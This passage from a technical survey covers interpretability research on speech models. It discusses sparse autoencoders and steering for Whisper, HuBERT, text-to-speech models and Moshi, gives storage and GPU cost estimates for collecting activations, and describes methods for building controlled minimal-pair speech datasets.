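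The duration of steering is another likely factor. PersonaPlex did best with three steered frames and gradually got worse with more. A few damaged frames might go unnoticed while the model is breaking off its speech, whereas LAION altered every frame of a performance.

LAION suspects that audio tokens are more fragile than text. That may be part of the explanation, but PersonaPlex also generates audio tokens and withstood brief steering. The emotion vectors pointed largely away from good recording quality, with a cosine of −0.75 at layer 20, but removing that component didn't prevent the collapse, so it can't be the whole explanation.

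The experiment also didn't steer the properties that were easiest to read. It covered six emotions and overall quality, but none of the 57 voice qualities, such as whispering. LAION has already computed a vector for whispering. Adding it at layer 12 for a few frames at a time, with strengths from 0.01 to 0.2, would be a more promising test of whether readable properties can be controlled.

### What the weights made possible

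| Study | What open weights made possible | What is still correlation or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Sternberg and colleagues | Reading every layer; training variants from an open text model | Whether the internal transcript helps the model recall facts |
| Ògúnrèmí and colleagues | Comparing adapter outputs with the token table | Whether training in translation causes English meanings to appear |
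| Billa | Probing and erasing directions | Whether the models need text to understand speech or only to write answers |
| Nakai and colleagues | Finding neurons and overwriting them | Whether shared input neurons matter; whether any of this applies to spoken output |
| Riera and colleagues | Connecting two copies and recording both | Everything about the link between internal states and turn-taking |
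| Chang and colleagues | Reading and steering three full-duplex models | Whether the vector improves listening directly or by stopping speech |
| LAION | Recording and changing activations at every layer | Whether the model uses the emotion information that probes can read |

Most of this work needed only downloaded weights. Chang and colleagues, four people at one university, trained no models. They name the small number of open full-duplex models as a limit on their evaluation. But Sternberg and colleagues, who gave the clearest answer about training, needed public speech collections, training code and enough compute to build their own versions.

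## Sparse autoencoders trained on audio and speech models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn features without labels, so a researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Several teams have trained SAEs on speech recognisers, speech encoders and text-to-speech models, but nobody seems to have published one for a full speech-to-speech model.

### The equations

An SAE usually consists of two matrices and their biases. For an activation x, it computes

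z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has one entry for each feature and usually has several times as many entries as x. The function σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each weighted by that feature's value in z.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a common training loss:

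L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures how badly the SAE copies the activation. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values in z, so training pushes them towards zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy worse.

Suppose the encoder's raw scores for four features are 0.2, 3.1, −0.4 and 1.5. The simplest σ, ReLU, replaces the negative score with 0, so the penalty is λ × 4.8. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest scores, so with k = 2 it keeps 3.1 and 1.5 and needs no penalty. JumpReLU, which *LangFIR* (2026) describes alongside the other two, keeps only scores above a learned threshold, so a threshold of 1 would keep the same two scores.

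BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch. With k = 50 and 100 frames, it keeps the 5,000 largest scores across all the frames. This seems well suited to audio, because a frame with laughter over speech can use 80 features while a silent one uses 10.

### Training on speech, step by step

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on each layer of HuBERT and of the Whisper speech recogniser's encoder.

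1. They mixed recordings from many collections, so that an average batch was about 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds.
2. They ran the model and saved the layer's activation for every frame, at 50 frames a second.
3. They kept 250,000 of these vectors in a buffer and drew 2,500 at random for each batch. Consecutive frames resemble each other, so a batch taken from one stretch of audio would have little variety.
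4. They scaled each vector to length 1, passed it through the SAE and adjusted the weights to reduce ‖x − x̂‖². They did this 200,000 times.
5. They checked the reconstruction error and how many features were ever active. They also put the SAE's copy back into Whisper in place of the original activation, which raised its word error rate only from 5.1% to 5.2%.
6. For each feature they wanted to understand, they found the frames that activated it most and examined the sound around them.

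The chosen autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight times the length of the activation vector, with an average of 50 active per frame. A version with four times as many features reconstructed the activations about equally well.

The mix of recordings affects what the SAE can learn. A researcher studying Moshi would want conversations with pauses and interruptions and could probably leave out most of the music.

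### From Whisper's phonemes to whole encoders

EllenaR (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, trained an early audio SAE on the smallest Whisper model. EllenaR searched 10,000 two-second clips for those that most activated each feature, turned up the volume at the moment of highest activation and listened. Many features corresponded to phonemes. Single neurons often did too, but some also responded more weakly to a different sound, which EllenaR would have missed by listening only to the strongest examples.

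Sadov's *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, supported by Mozilla, extended this work to the much larger Whisper large-v3 in November 2024. One of its features was active in the gaps between words where a comma would go, and multiplying it by 100 filled the transcript with commas. In the smallest model, turning down a "th" feature removed "th" from several words. Both demonstrations used the same recording, so they are more useful as illustrations than as evidence.

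Sadov's SAEs with an L1 penalty reconstructed activations more accurately than the TopK ones, but training them on background sounds kept failing. TopK training was stable but produced many dead features, which never become active.

Aparin and colleagues studied every encoder layer and tested whether the features were stable across random seeds. They used a different seed to train a second SAE on the same HuBERT activations, and counted two features as matching if more than half of the frames that activated at least one of them activated both. The table gives the results on recorded speech.

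| HuBERT layer | Features with a match, out of 6,144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

Aparin and colleagues summarise this by saying that more than 50% of features stay consistent, but that is true of only two of these five layers. Some unmatched features may be dead, which would make the early layers look less stable than they are. Only 50 to 180 features per layer matched between HuBERT and Whisper, so a dictionary for one speech model may be of little use for understanding another.

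Aparin and colleagues found single features that identify whispering in HuBERT's layers 1 to 5, which are among the unstable early layers. The best feature, in layer 4, had an F1 score of 0.6 (F1 combines the share of whispered clips a feature catches with the share of its detections that are correct). Before relying on that feature, a researcher should check that it also appears in the SAE trained from the other seed.

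Other properties were spread over many features. A classifier needed only 10 to 150 features to tell men from women or clean speech from noisy speech, but removing a property completely took around 2,000. Erasing the spoken letter "A" took 1,152 features and left the other vowels recognisable. Aparin and colleagues note that in text models, removing a few tens of SAE features can erase a concept.

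They also labeled features with phonemes and reported 92% accuracy for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. But a frame counted as correct if any active feature had the right label, even if others had wrong ones, so these scores are probably inflated.

Their most practical result was getting Whisper to mistake noise for speech less often. Adjusting 100 SAE features lowered the average rate of false detections from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.2% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the adjustment nearly eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%. An ordinary steering vector was less effective. On WHAM, a collection of background noise, it lowered false detections from 51% to 32%, while the SAE lowered them to 14%. Neither method's steering direction came from WHAM, but the SAE was trained partly on it. The two methods also ran at different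 strengths, so the vector might have done better with more tuning. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) also applies SAEs to this problem.

### Language models that hear or speak

*AR&D* (Faisal, Huy et al., 2026) trained SAEs on three layers of Qwen2-Audio's language model. Changing features linked to an emotion moved the model's answer from "neutral" to "happy" in 75% of cases and from "happy" to "angry" in 47%. Changing the model's raw neurons in the same way worked in 13% and 4% of cases. Qwen2-Audio answers in text, so the experiment changed how the model described a voice and did not test changes to generated speech.

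Two studies in 2026 used SAEs to change generated speech. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, worked on IndexTTS2, which generates speech tokens with a language model and then converts them to sound. They created 56,000 training utterances by combining 400 texts, 20 voices and seven emotions. Their SAE had 4,096 features, 32 of them active at a time. To prevent dead features, they trained some inactive ones to predict what the active ones had missed:

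L_aux = ‖(x − x̂) − x̃‖²

where x̃ is the inactive features' contribution. This seems to have worked, as they found no dead features.

They then scored each feature by how much more often it appeared in emotional sentences than in neutral ones with the same words and voice. For anger, the top six features appeared in every angry sentence and in none of the neutral ones. Adding a constant to those six made neutral speech sound angry. The table compares this with changing six random features and with global steering, which uses the average difference between emotional and neutral activations. Where a cell has three figures, they are for anger, happiness and sadness.

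| Measure | Selected features | Global steering | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target emotion | 0.912, 0.885, 0.880 | 0.910, 0.879, 0.876 | 0.892, 0.813, 0.858 |
| Word error rate (%) | 0.3, 2.2, 1.5 | 0.1, 4.0, 1.9 | 1.4, 6.0, 1.7 |
| Similarity to the original speaker | 0.569, 0.515, 0.481 | 0.552, 0.495, 0.516 | 0.628, 0.461, 0.637 |
| Listeners' rating of the emotion, out of 5 | 3.22 | 3.10 | 1.82 |
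| Listeners' rating of naturalness, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.38 | 3.22 |

Steering with the SAE beat global steering by a tiny margin on the automatic measure of emotion and by a small margin with the 20 listeners. Its advantage may be larger under strong steering, where its word error rate was 0.57%, compared with 2.86% for global steering. On the automatic measure, random features scored almost the same for anger as the selected ones, but listeners rated the random features far lower overall. Someone using only the automatic measure could therefore conclude that nearly any six features would work.

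A single feature can have a narrower effect. Du and colleagues tested one that raised the average pitch by 23 Hz and made the voice louder without significantly changing the length of the sentence. Researchers can use such features to separate a complex change such as "angrier" into its parts, which they can't do with global steering.

Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied CosyVoice3, whose language model handles text and speech tokens in one sequence. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features at several layers and sorted the features by where they were most active. At layer 12, 47% responded to both text and speech. At layer 20, 4% did, and 74% responded mainly to speech.

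Changing one layer-20 feature at a time had large effects:

| Feature | Measure | No steering | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | Estimated probability of laughter | 0.015 | 0.791 |
| Speaker's gender | Estimated probability that the voice is male | 0.629 | 0.063 or 0.944 |
| Speaking rate | Length of voiced speech | 3.96 s | 2.75 s or 10.57 s |

Koriagin and colleagues write that the spoken content survived the change in speaking rate, but they report no word error rate. They also replaced each activation with the SAE's reconstruction from the edited features, and at layer 20 the SAE's reconstruction captured only 82% of the variation in the original. Adding only the change to the original activation h, giving h + W_dec(z′ − z), where z and z′ are the SAE features before and after editing, would avoid losing the remaining 18%.

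### Which audio SAEs anyone can download

| Model and source | Location of the SAE | Checkpoints | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny (EllenaR) | Encoder, residual stream | None mentioned | Partial, linked in the comments |
| Whisper tiny and large-v3 (Sadov) | Encoder, residual stream | Yes | Yes |
| HuBERT and Whisper (Aparin and colleagues) | Every encoder layer | Yes, according to the paper | Yes, according to the paper |
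| Qwen2-Audio (Faisal and colleagues) | Language-model layers 5, 16 and 26 | None announced; examples online | None announced |
| IndexTTS2 (Du and colleagues) | Language-model layer 16 | None announced; demonstration online | None announced |
| CosyVoice3 (Koriagin and colleagues) | Several language-model layers | None announced | None announced |

Outside speech, *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) applied SAEs to MusicGen, and Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on neural audio codecs.

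All the released checkpoints in the table are for models that can't speak, so anyone who wants to check the laughter feature in CosyVoice3 has to train a new SAE. The new SAE may not contain the same feature.

A limited search of preprints found no SAE for Moshi, GLM-4-Voice or Qwen-Omni, though one could exist without a paper, for example as a checkpoint on Hugging Face. Qwen3-Omni's Talker and GLM-4-Voice should be easier to start with, because both generate speech tokens one position at a time, as CosyVoice3 does.

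Sorting Moshi's features would require a different method. Koriagin and colleagues could tell whether a feature responded to text or speech because each position in CosyVoice3 holds one or the other, whereas Moshi adds all its streams together at every position. If a feature activated during a laugh, a researcher would need to change one stream at a time to find out whether it responded to the user laughing, to Moshi laughing or to the word "haha".

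### Who listens to the features?

An SAE produces thousands of unnamed features. For text models, researchers give a language model the passages that most activate a feature and ask it what the passages have in common. They then check the answer, for example by testing whether the description picks out new passages that activate the feature.

Someone has to listen to audio clips to work out what a feature represents. Playing ten one-second clips for each of the 16,384 features in a single layer of CosyVoice3 would take about 45 hours, not counting the time to write notes. The relevant sound may last only 40 milliseconds, the length of one CosyVoice3 speech token, so the listener also has to work out which part of the clip matters.

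Audio models can describe features instead of people, but they often miss what is specific to speech. When Aparin and colleagues used an audio captioning model, it described a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking". The model was trained mostly on music and everyday sounds, and it did better with alarms and birdsong. Paek and colleagues likewise judged that audio models could not yet describe features as reliably as language models do for text.

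Koriagin and colleagues measured the gap with Gemini 3.0 Pro, a stronger model. Gemini named each layer-20 feature from its five strongest examples, then rated how well other examples fitted the name. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, text features scored 0.921, speech features 0.653, and features that responded to both 0.558. Speech features may have scored low because they are less coherent, or because Gemini is worse at recognizing what the clips share. Koriagin and colleagues point out that using the same model to write and check the names could inflate the scores, since it might repeat its mistakes. Asking people to rate the same clips would help explain the low speech score and check for inflation.

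Faisal and colleagues had expert listeners check the names that models gave to features. One model captioned the four clips that best represented each feature, and another summarised the captions into a name. The listeners rated 50 of these names for fit, giving an average of 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for names given to raw neurons. This is encouraging, but the team named only the 5,000 features whose clips were most alike, so the rating doesn't apply to the whole dictionary.

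Their method of choosing clips also favours long sounds, because it multiplies a feature's average activation by the share of the clip in which the feature is active. A feature with strength 1 in all 50 frames of a clip scores 1 × 1 = 1. A feature with strength 10 in a single frame scores 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. A feature for whispering that lasts a whole sentence would therefore tend to score higher than one for a short "k" sound.

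Researchers can avoid part of the problem by using labels they already have. A forced aligner can show which phoneme was being spoken whenever a feature was active, and ordinary software can measure pitch and loudness. To test whether a feature responds to whispering, researchers can compare its activity on matched recordings of whispered and normal speech. These methods are reliable, but they only find properties that someone thought to label.

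### Do the doubts about SAEs apply more strongly to audio?

One doubt about SAEs in general is that their features depend on the random seed, which suggests that some come from the training run rather than the model. The HuBERT results support this for the early layers. Researchers usually respond by training several SAEs and trusting only the features that recur, and the later layers have plenty of those. Aparin and colleagues didn't compare seeds on a text model, so it isn't clear whether audio SAEs are less consistent than text ones. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. When Du and colleagues increased theirs to 10,240 features, the SAE reconstructed activations more accurately but split emotions into more pieces that were harder to interpret.

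SAEs may also be no better than simple probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found no advantage for SAE features on several classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which Aparin and colleagues cite. Similarly, in CosyVoice3, a probe on the raw activations separated laughter from neutral speech perfectly from layer 8 onwards, while the best single SAE feature scored between 0.70 and 0.93 at those layers. However, the laughs and the neutral speech came from different collections, so both the probe and the SAE feature may have partly detected differences in recording quality.

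Steering doesn't always need an SAE either. Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, found one direction v for speaking rate by slowing down and speeding up 500 recordings. Instead of adding a fixed amount of v, they moved each activation h to a chosen point along it:

h ← h + (target − s(h)) × v

Here v has length 1 and s(h) is the activation's current position along v, so the push shrinks as the activation approaches the target. On Qwen3-TTS, this method slowed speech from 3.54 to 2.14 words a second with a word error rate of 8.6%, compared with 6.6% before steering. Adding a fixed amount at the same setting raised the word error rate to 86.1%. Nobody has compared this method with the speaking-rate feature from CosyVoice3 on the same model, so it is unclear which is better.

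*Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs steer text models much better than earlier work suggested if researchers choose the features using labelled data, though still slightly worse than a written instruction. This method should carry over well to audio because it uses labels instead of automatic descriptions.

A stronger argument for SAEs is that they can reveal features nobody thought to look for. This is harder with audio because someone still has to recognise what an unexpected feature responds to, and automatic labelling is much less reliable for sound. For testing whether Moshi represents whispering, a probe trained on matched recordings is simpler and probably more accurate than an SAE. An SAE is more useful when the researcher doesn't know what to label, for example when studying what changes inside Moshi just before it interrupts.

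## How much activation data speech produces and what it costs

A sparse autoencoder for Moshi would have to learn from hundreds of millions of activations. Five numbers determine how much space they take up:

bytes = seconds × frames per second × layers × width × bytes per number

Width is the length of each activation vector. The formula counts one vector per layer per frame, which is enough for most probes and SAEs.

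### One hour of Moshi

According to Défossez and colleagues, Moshi's backbone has 32 layers of width 4,096 and runs at 12.5 frames a second. In the usual 16-bit format, each number takes 2 bytes, so an hour of conversation gives

3,600 × 12.5 = 45,000 vectors per layer

45,000 × 4,096 × 2 = 0.37 GB per layer

0.37 × 32 = 11.8 GB for the backbone

This figure covers both speakers in the conversation, because Moshi combines their tokens before the first layer. It doubles only when two copies of Moshi talk to each other, as in the experiment by Riera and colleagues, because each copy computes its own activations.

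The depth transformer, with six layers of width 1,024 and eight audio tokens per frame, adds

45,000 × 8 × 6 × 1,024 × 2 = 4.4 GB

Other internal values can take much more space. The intermediate vectors in the backbone's feed-forward layers have 11,264 numbers each and take up 32 GB per hour of audio. Attention weights could reach 276 GB per hour, because each layer has 32 heads and each head can attend to up to 3,000 earlier frames.

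The backbone's input, which consists of Mimi's tokens for both speakers and Moshi's text, takes up about 1 MB an hour. The backbone's activations are about 11,000 times larger, but anyone who keeps the tokens can recompute them.

### Text and other speech models

If the two people speak at a combined 150 words a minute and each word takes 1.3 text tokens, the transcript of an hour has 11,700 tokens. That is 3.25 tokens a second, which fits Défossez and colleagues' estimate of three to four. A text model with the same dimensions as Moshi's backbone would produce 3.1 GB of activations from this transcript, so activations from speech take up about four times as much space as those from text.

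| Model and input | Positions per second | Layers × width | One layer, one hour | All layers, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model of Moshi's size, transcript | 3.25 | 32 × 4,096 | 0.10 GB | 3.1 GB |
| Moshi's backbone | 12.5 | 32 × 4,096 | 0.37 GB | 11.8 GB |
| Moshi's depth transformer | 100 | 6 × 1,024 | 0.74 GB | 4.4 GB |
| GLM-4-Voice | 12.5 | 40 × 4,096 | 0.37 GB | 14.7 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker | 25 | 28 × 3,584 | 0.65 GB | 18.1 GB |
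| Qwen3-Omni's Thinker | 12.5 | 48 × 2,048 | 0.18 GB | 8.8 GB |
| Whisper small, encoder | 50 | 12 × 768 | 0.28 GB | 3.3 GB |
| Whisper large-v3, encoder | 50 | 32 × 1,280 | 0.46 GB | 14.7 GB |

The dimensions for GLM-4-Voice and the two Thinkers are those of the text models they were built on, so they are worth checking against the downloaded configuration files before buying disks. Their rows include only positions that hold audio, so text tokens add to the totals. If GLM-4-Voice speaks for half of the hour, the text of its replies adds about 6,000 positions to the 45,000 audio positions.

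The volume of activation data depends on vector length and the number of layers as well as frame rate. Whisper small produces four times as many frames per second as Moshi but needs less than a third of the space, because it has shorter vectors and fewer layers. Whisper also pads every clip to 30 seconds, so a two-second question produces 1,500 frames, of which only 100 contain the recording. A researcher who forgets to trim the padding will store 15 times as much data as needed.

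### How many hours an SAE needs

A billion activation vectors is a modest budget for an SAE on a text model. At 12.5 frames a second, a billion frames of Moshi would take

1,000,000,000 / 12.5 / 3,600 = 22,222 hours of audio

and storing them would take 8.2 TB for one layer or 262 TB for all 32.

Aparin and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on HuBERT and Whisper with about half as many vectors (200,000 steps × 2,500 vectors = 500 million). At 50 frames a second, that was just under 2,800 hours of audio. The same number of vectors from Moshi would require 11,100 hours.

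| Collection | Hours | Moshi frames | Share of one billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresso (expressive speech) | 41 | 1.8 million | 0.2% |
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 960 | 43 million | 4% |
| Fisher (telephone conversations) | 2,000 | 90 million | 9% |
| LibriHeavy (audiobooks) | 50,000 | 2.25 billion | 225% |
| Libri-Light (audiobooks) | 60,000 | 2.7 billion | 270% |

There is more than enough audio of people reading aloud. (LibriHeavy is drawn from Libri-Light, so the last two rows can't be added together.) But an audiobook has one speaker and no interruptions, so an SAE trained on audiobooks would probably learn little about turn-taking. Fisher has a separate channel for each speaker, which suits Moshi well, but it would cover less than a tenth of the data budget.

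A researcher can run each Fisher call through Moshi twice, with a different speaker in Moshi's role each time. This gives 180 million different activations but no new conversations. Connecting two copies of Moshi can generate unlimited new conversations, but the SAE then learns from model-generated speech instead of human speech.

A billion frames may also be more than an SAE needs. Aparin and colleagues compared their finished HuBERT SAEs with copies saved halfway through training. In layer 10, 5,049 of the 6,144 features (82%) had a match in the halfway copy, compared with only 25% in layer 1. Half the data would have been enough to find most of the features in layer 10, but the early layers, where they found the features for whispering, were still changing.

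### Why neighbouring frames repeat each other

The number of frames overstates how much information they contain. Speech sounds in the sentences studied by Saloev and colleagues lasted about 80 milliseconds on average, which is four frames in HuBERT and one in Moshi. A held vowel or a pause produces a run of similar inputs. Activations in neighbouring frames are also similar because attention gives them access to nearly the same earlier context.

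A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If a measurement has a correlation of ρ from one frame to the next, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, then n frames are worth about

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones for estimating an average. With ρ = 0.5, the 45,000 frames in an hour of Moshi are worth 15,000. With ρ = 0.9, they are worth about 2,400. These values of ρ are only illustrations, but measuring the real ones would take a few minutes of audio.

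The value of ρ also depends on the property being probed. The part of an activation that reflects the current speech sound can change every frame, while the part that reflects the speaker's sex should hardly change during a call. For a probe on sex, an hour of one person talking is close to a single example, despite its 45,000 frames. Similarly, a fully whispered sentence is close to a single example for a probe on whispering. The number of speakers and recordings matters much more for these probes than the number of frames. The researcher also has to keep all of a speaker's recordings in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe can score well by recognising near-copies of frames from its training data.

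The 2,800 hours of speech that Aparin and colleagues used would give only 125 million Moshi frames, compared with 500 million HuBERT frames. Redundancy also makes this difference less important, since both sets of frames cover the same speech. It would be sensible to start with 2,800 hours and add more only if the features kept changing. Moshi may well need more, because its vectors are over five times as wide as HuBERT's.

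### Storing less

The best way to avoid storing activations on disk is usually to train SAEs on them as the model produces them. For one layer of Moshi, a buffer like the one Aparin and colleagues used would take 2 GB of memory. They trained the SAEs for all layers in the same run, so the speech model processed each recording only once. But testing a new idea, such as a different dictionary size, requires running the speech model again. Saving the codec and text tokens and recording the software version makes the repeat run comparable with the first.

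Sampling frames at random is nearly as simple. Keeping one in ten reduces an hour of Moshi's backbone activations to 1.2 GB and removes much of the repetition, so it suits SAE training. It is bad for studying particular moments, because if the word "locked" spans five frames, there is only a 41% chance of keeping any of them.

Averaging over words leaves about 9,000 vectors an hour, a fifth of the original number. Wang and colleagues kept only one vector per recording in their accent study, which was reasonable because an accent runs through the whole recording. Averaging over words discards the order of events within a word and the pauses between words. It also makes the vectors harder for an SAE to decompose, because the average of five frames with 50 active features each could contain up to 250. For whole recordings, Aparin and colleagues instead applied the SAE to each frame and then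 took each feature's maximum, which preserves a brief cough that an average would dilute.

Dropping silent frames greatly reduces the activation data from conversation, since each person is quiet for much of the time. This is risky with Moshi because what the model computes in those frames determines whether it starts talking, so removing them would remove the evidence about why it interrupts. Aparin and colleagues also found two HuBERT features that mark the beginning and end of speech, and a careless silence filter could cut the frames around those boundaries. The filter also has to measure loudness, because Moshi has no fixed token for silence and generates tokens that decode to a nearly silent waveform.

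Saving fewer layers cuts the volume in proportion. Eight of Moshi's 32 layers take up 2.9 GB an hour. The skipped layers may contain different features, though. In HuBERT, only 4% of the SAE features in layer 4 had a match in layer 7, and 24% of those in layer 10 had one in layer 12. Some of this mismatch comes from instability in the SAEs, since two SAEs trained on the same layer don't match fully either. Even so, running lightweight probes on a small sample from every layer and then choosing which layers to save makes more sense than saving every fourth layer.

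A codec with a lower frame rate reduces the number of positions, but an existing model can't switch codecs without further training, so this is an option for groups that train their own models. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) compares small speech models trained on tokens at 12.5 and 25 frames a second, and the lower rate halved the number of training steps. At 12.5 frames a second, training for eight passes through 60,000 hours of audiobooks took 62 hours on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Lower frame rates are less precise in time, and at 6.25 frames a second an average frame would contain two speech sounds.

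Once an SAE exists, a researcher can store its active features instead of the activations. Storing fifty features per frame, with 2 bytes for each feature's index and 2 for its strength, takes 200 bytes instead of 8,192, but loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### What a university group would pay

Renting an H100, a common data-centre GPU, cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 according to an index of completed rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Amazon charged $5.97 per GPU-hour for prepaid blocks (IntuitionLabs, *H100 Rental Prices Compared*, 2025, updated October 2026).

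The estimates below use the range from $2.74 to $5.97. They assume a 7B model needs 14 billion operations per frame and the GPU performs 300 trillion operations a second, about a third of its peak. The SAE has 32,768 features, eight times the width of the backbone.

| Job | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record all layers for 2,000 two-second questions (13 GB) | Under 1 | Under $6 |
| Train an SAE on one layer with a billion frames from existing recordings | 15 | $40–90 |
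| Train SAEs on all 32 layers from the same frames | 61 | $170–360 |
| Generate 800,000 three-second spoken replies, one at a time | 670 | $1,800–4,000 |
| Run a billion frames as live conversation, one at a time | 22,000 | $61,000–133,000 |

Real jobs run less smoothly, so a cautious group might multiply the SAE estimates by five. Even then, one layer would cost a few hundred dollars, so the group could afford a failed first attempt.

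The second and last rows differ so much because Moshi can process thousands of frames of an existing recording at once but must process a live conversation frame by frame. The last two rows assume that it does this at the speed of speech. Running 64 conversations in parallel would reduce the last row to about 350 hours, or roughly $1,000 at the lower price.

The fourth row shows the kind of experiment needed to trace how a whisper affects the sound of a reply. Patching each of 32 layers at each of 25 frames takes 800 runs per question, or 800,000 runs for 1,000 questions. This is affordable once, but using ten random seeds per run would raise the cost to at least $18,000. Attribution patching, or testing groups of frames first, would be a better use of the money.

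Storing activations can cost much more than recomputing them. An older price list, Lambda's *Train & fine-tune models on a GPU cloud built for AI workloads*, gives $0.20 per GB per month for shared storage. At that price, storing activations for a billion frames would cost about $1,600 a month for one layer and $52,000 for all 32. Running Moshi again to recompute them takes about 13 GPU-hours, or $36 at the lower rental price, which is less than storing one layer for a day. Storage may cost more now, since SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that demand for AI hardware has driven up the price of memory chips.

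GPU rental prices have also risen. SemiAnalysis puts one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January. Availability may be a bigger problem than price for a group without its own machines. SemiAnalysis described on-demand GPUs as sold out in early 2026. Prices may be easing for small customers. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* relays a report that rents for two newer chips fell 10% in November, and a remark by Elon Musk that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs. Moshi's weights are only about 15 GB, so a group can also do much of this work on a 24 GB consumer card.

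Cost therefore doesn't convincingly explain the lack of an SAE on Moshi, since the computing would cost less than a few weeks of a researcher's time. Compute is a stronger limit on work that covers many models or trains new ones. Aparin and colleagues had eight V100 GPUs and still cited computational constraints as their reason for not studying larger speech models in full. Repeating Sternberg and colleagues' training comparison with a model of Moshi's size would also take more than a weekend on a rented GPU.

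## Controlled recordings and datasets for testing speech models

Probing and patching work best with minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ in only one property. These are easy to write in text. For example, "The capital of Italy is" and "The capital of France is" differ by one word, and every other position matches. Speech is harder to control. A whispered "Is the back door locked?" lacks pitch, but it is also quieter and often slower than the same question in an ordinary voice. Anger changes pitch, loudness, speed and voice quality together, so a probe that separates angry recordings from neutral ones may only be detecting loudness.

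### Four ways to make a pair

Actors or volunteers can read the same sentence in different ways. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) studied four models that take in audio, using three collections of such recordings: IViE (430 recordings of questions and statements), CREMA-D (4,348 emotional recordings) and VESUS (10,073). Some of the internal features that most affected the models' answers about emotion tracked known acoustic signs of an aroused voice. This would be expected whether the models represent emotion or only loudness and pitch.

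Acted collections also tend to repeat a few sentences. RAVDESS has only two, including "Kids are talking by the door", the sentence that Qwen2-Audio had apparently memorised. Peng and Nuchged excluded results for any model trained on the collection being tested, such as DeSTA2.5 on CREMA-D, but researchers can do this only when developers name their training data.

Resynthesis edits the pitch or timing of an existing recording and leaves the rest alone, as in the 48 model recordings used in the study by Vigneaux and Cole. It gives the most control, but real questions differ from statements in more than pitch, and the editing can leave traces. De Seyssel, Lavechin and colleagues (2023) dealt with the traces in *ProsAudit, a prosodic benchmark for self-supervised speech models* by editing both recordings in each pair. They removed the pauses from radio news recordings and inserted a 400-millisecond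 pause either at a natural boundary or at an unnatural point, so both versions have the same length and the same kind of edit.

The SALMon test suite (Maimon, Roth and Adi, *Salmon*, 2024) is less careful about this. Its emotion task compares an untouched recording with one that switches to another emotion partway through, and checks which one a model assigns a higher probability. A model could score the original higher just because the join in the other recording sounds strange. The model pGSLM scored the original higher only 40.5% of the time, which is below chance and suggests that something other than emotion affected its scores. Splicing the original with a second take in the same emotion would make the comparison fairer.

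Text-to-speech can vary how hundreds of sentences are spoken while keeping their wording fixed, at little cost. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) generated 189 sentences in two emotions each and asked models to choose the reply that suited the speaker's tone. Gemini-3-Pro chose correctly 55.2% of the time when it heard one version. When it heard both and had to match them to the replies, it scored 84.3%, so the difference between the versions is audible. But five human listeners, who heard one version at a time, scored between 62% and 100%, so some of the pairs may be unclear.

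Speech synthesisers often fail to follow instructions. In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026), researchers prompted Qwen3-TTS to speak with either lively or flat pitch. The standard deviation of pitch averaged 39.7 Hz in the lively clips and 35.0 Hz in the flat ones, a small difference given that this measure varied by about 15 Hz within each group. The researchers generated many candidates and kept those that differed mainly in the intended property.

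This filtering can remove most of the material. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) synthesised 1,100 sentences with two stress patterns each for a training set on stress. An automatic stress detector accepted 1,311 of the 4,400 clips, and only 200 sentences still had both patterns, so a study that needed pairs would have lost 82% of the sentences.

Voice conversion changes who seems to be speaking but keeps the words. Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *Hear Me Out*, built a platform where a user asks a speech-to-speech model a question, asks it again in a converted voice, and sees the two replies side by side. This is a quick way to notice a possible bias. As an experiment it has a flaw, because only the second voice has been through the converter. Organisers of *The Voice Conversion Challenge 2018* (2018) warned listeners that some samples might sound degraded. Converters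 have improved since then, but a model may react to traces that people can't hear. It would be better to convert both questions and measure

effect = reply to (A converted to B) − reply to (A converted to A′)

where A′ is a different person with the same accent and gender as A. Models also answer the same recording differently from one run to the next, so each voice needs several replies.

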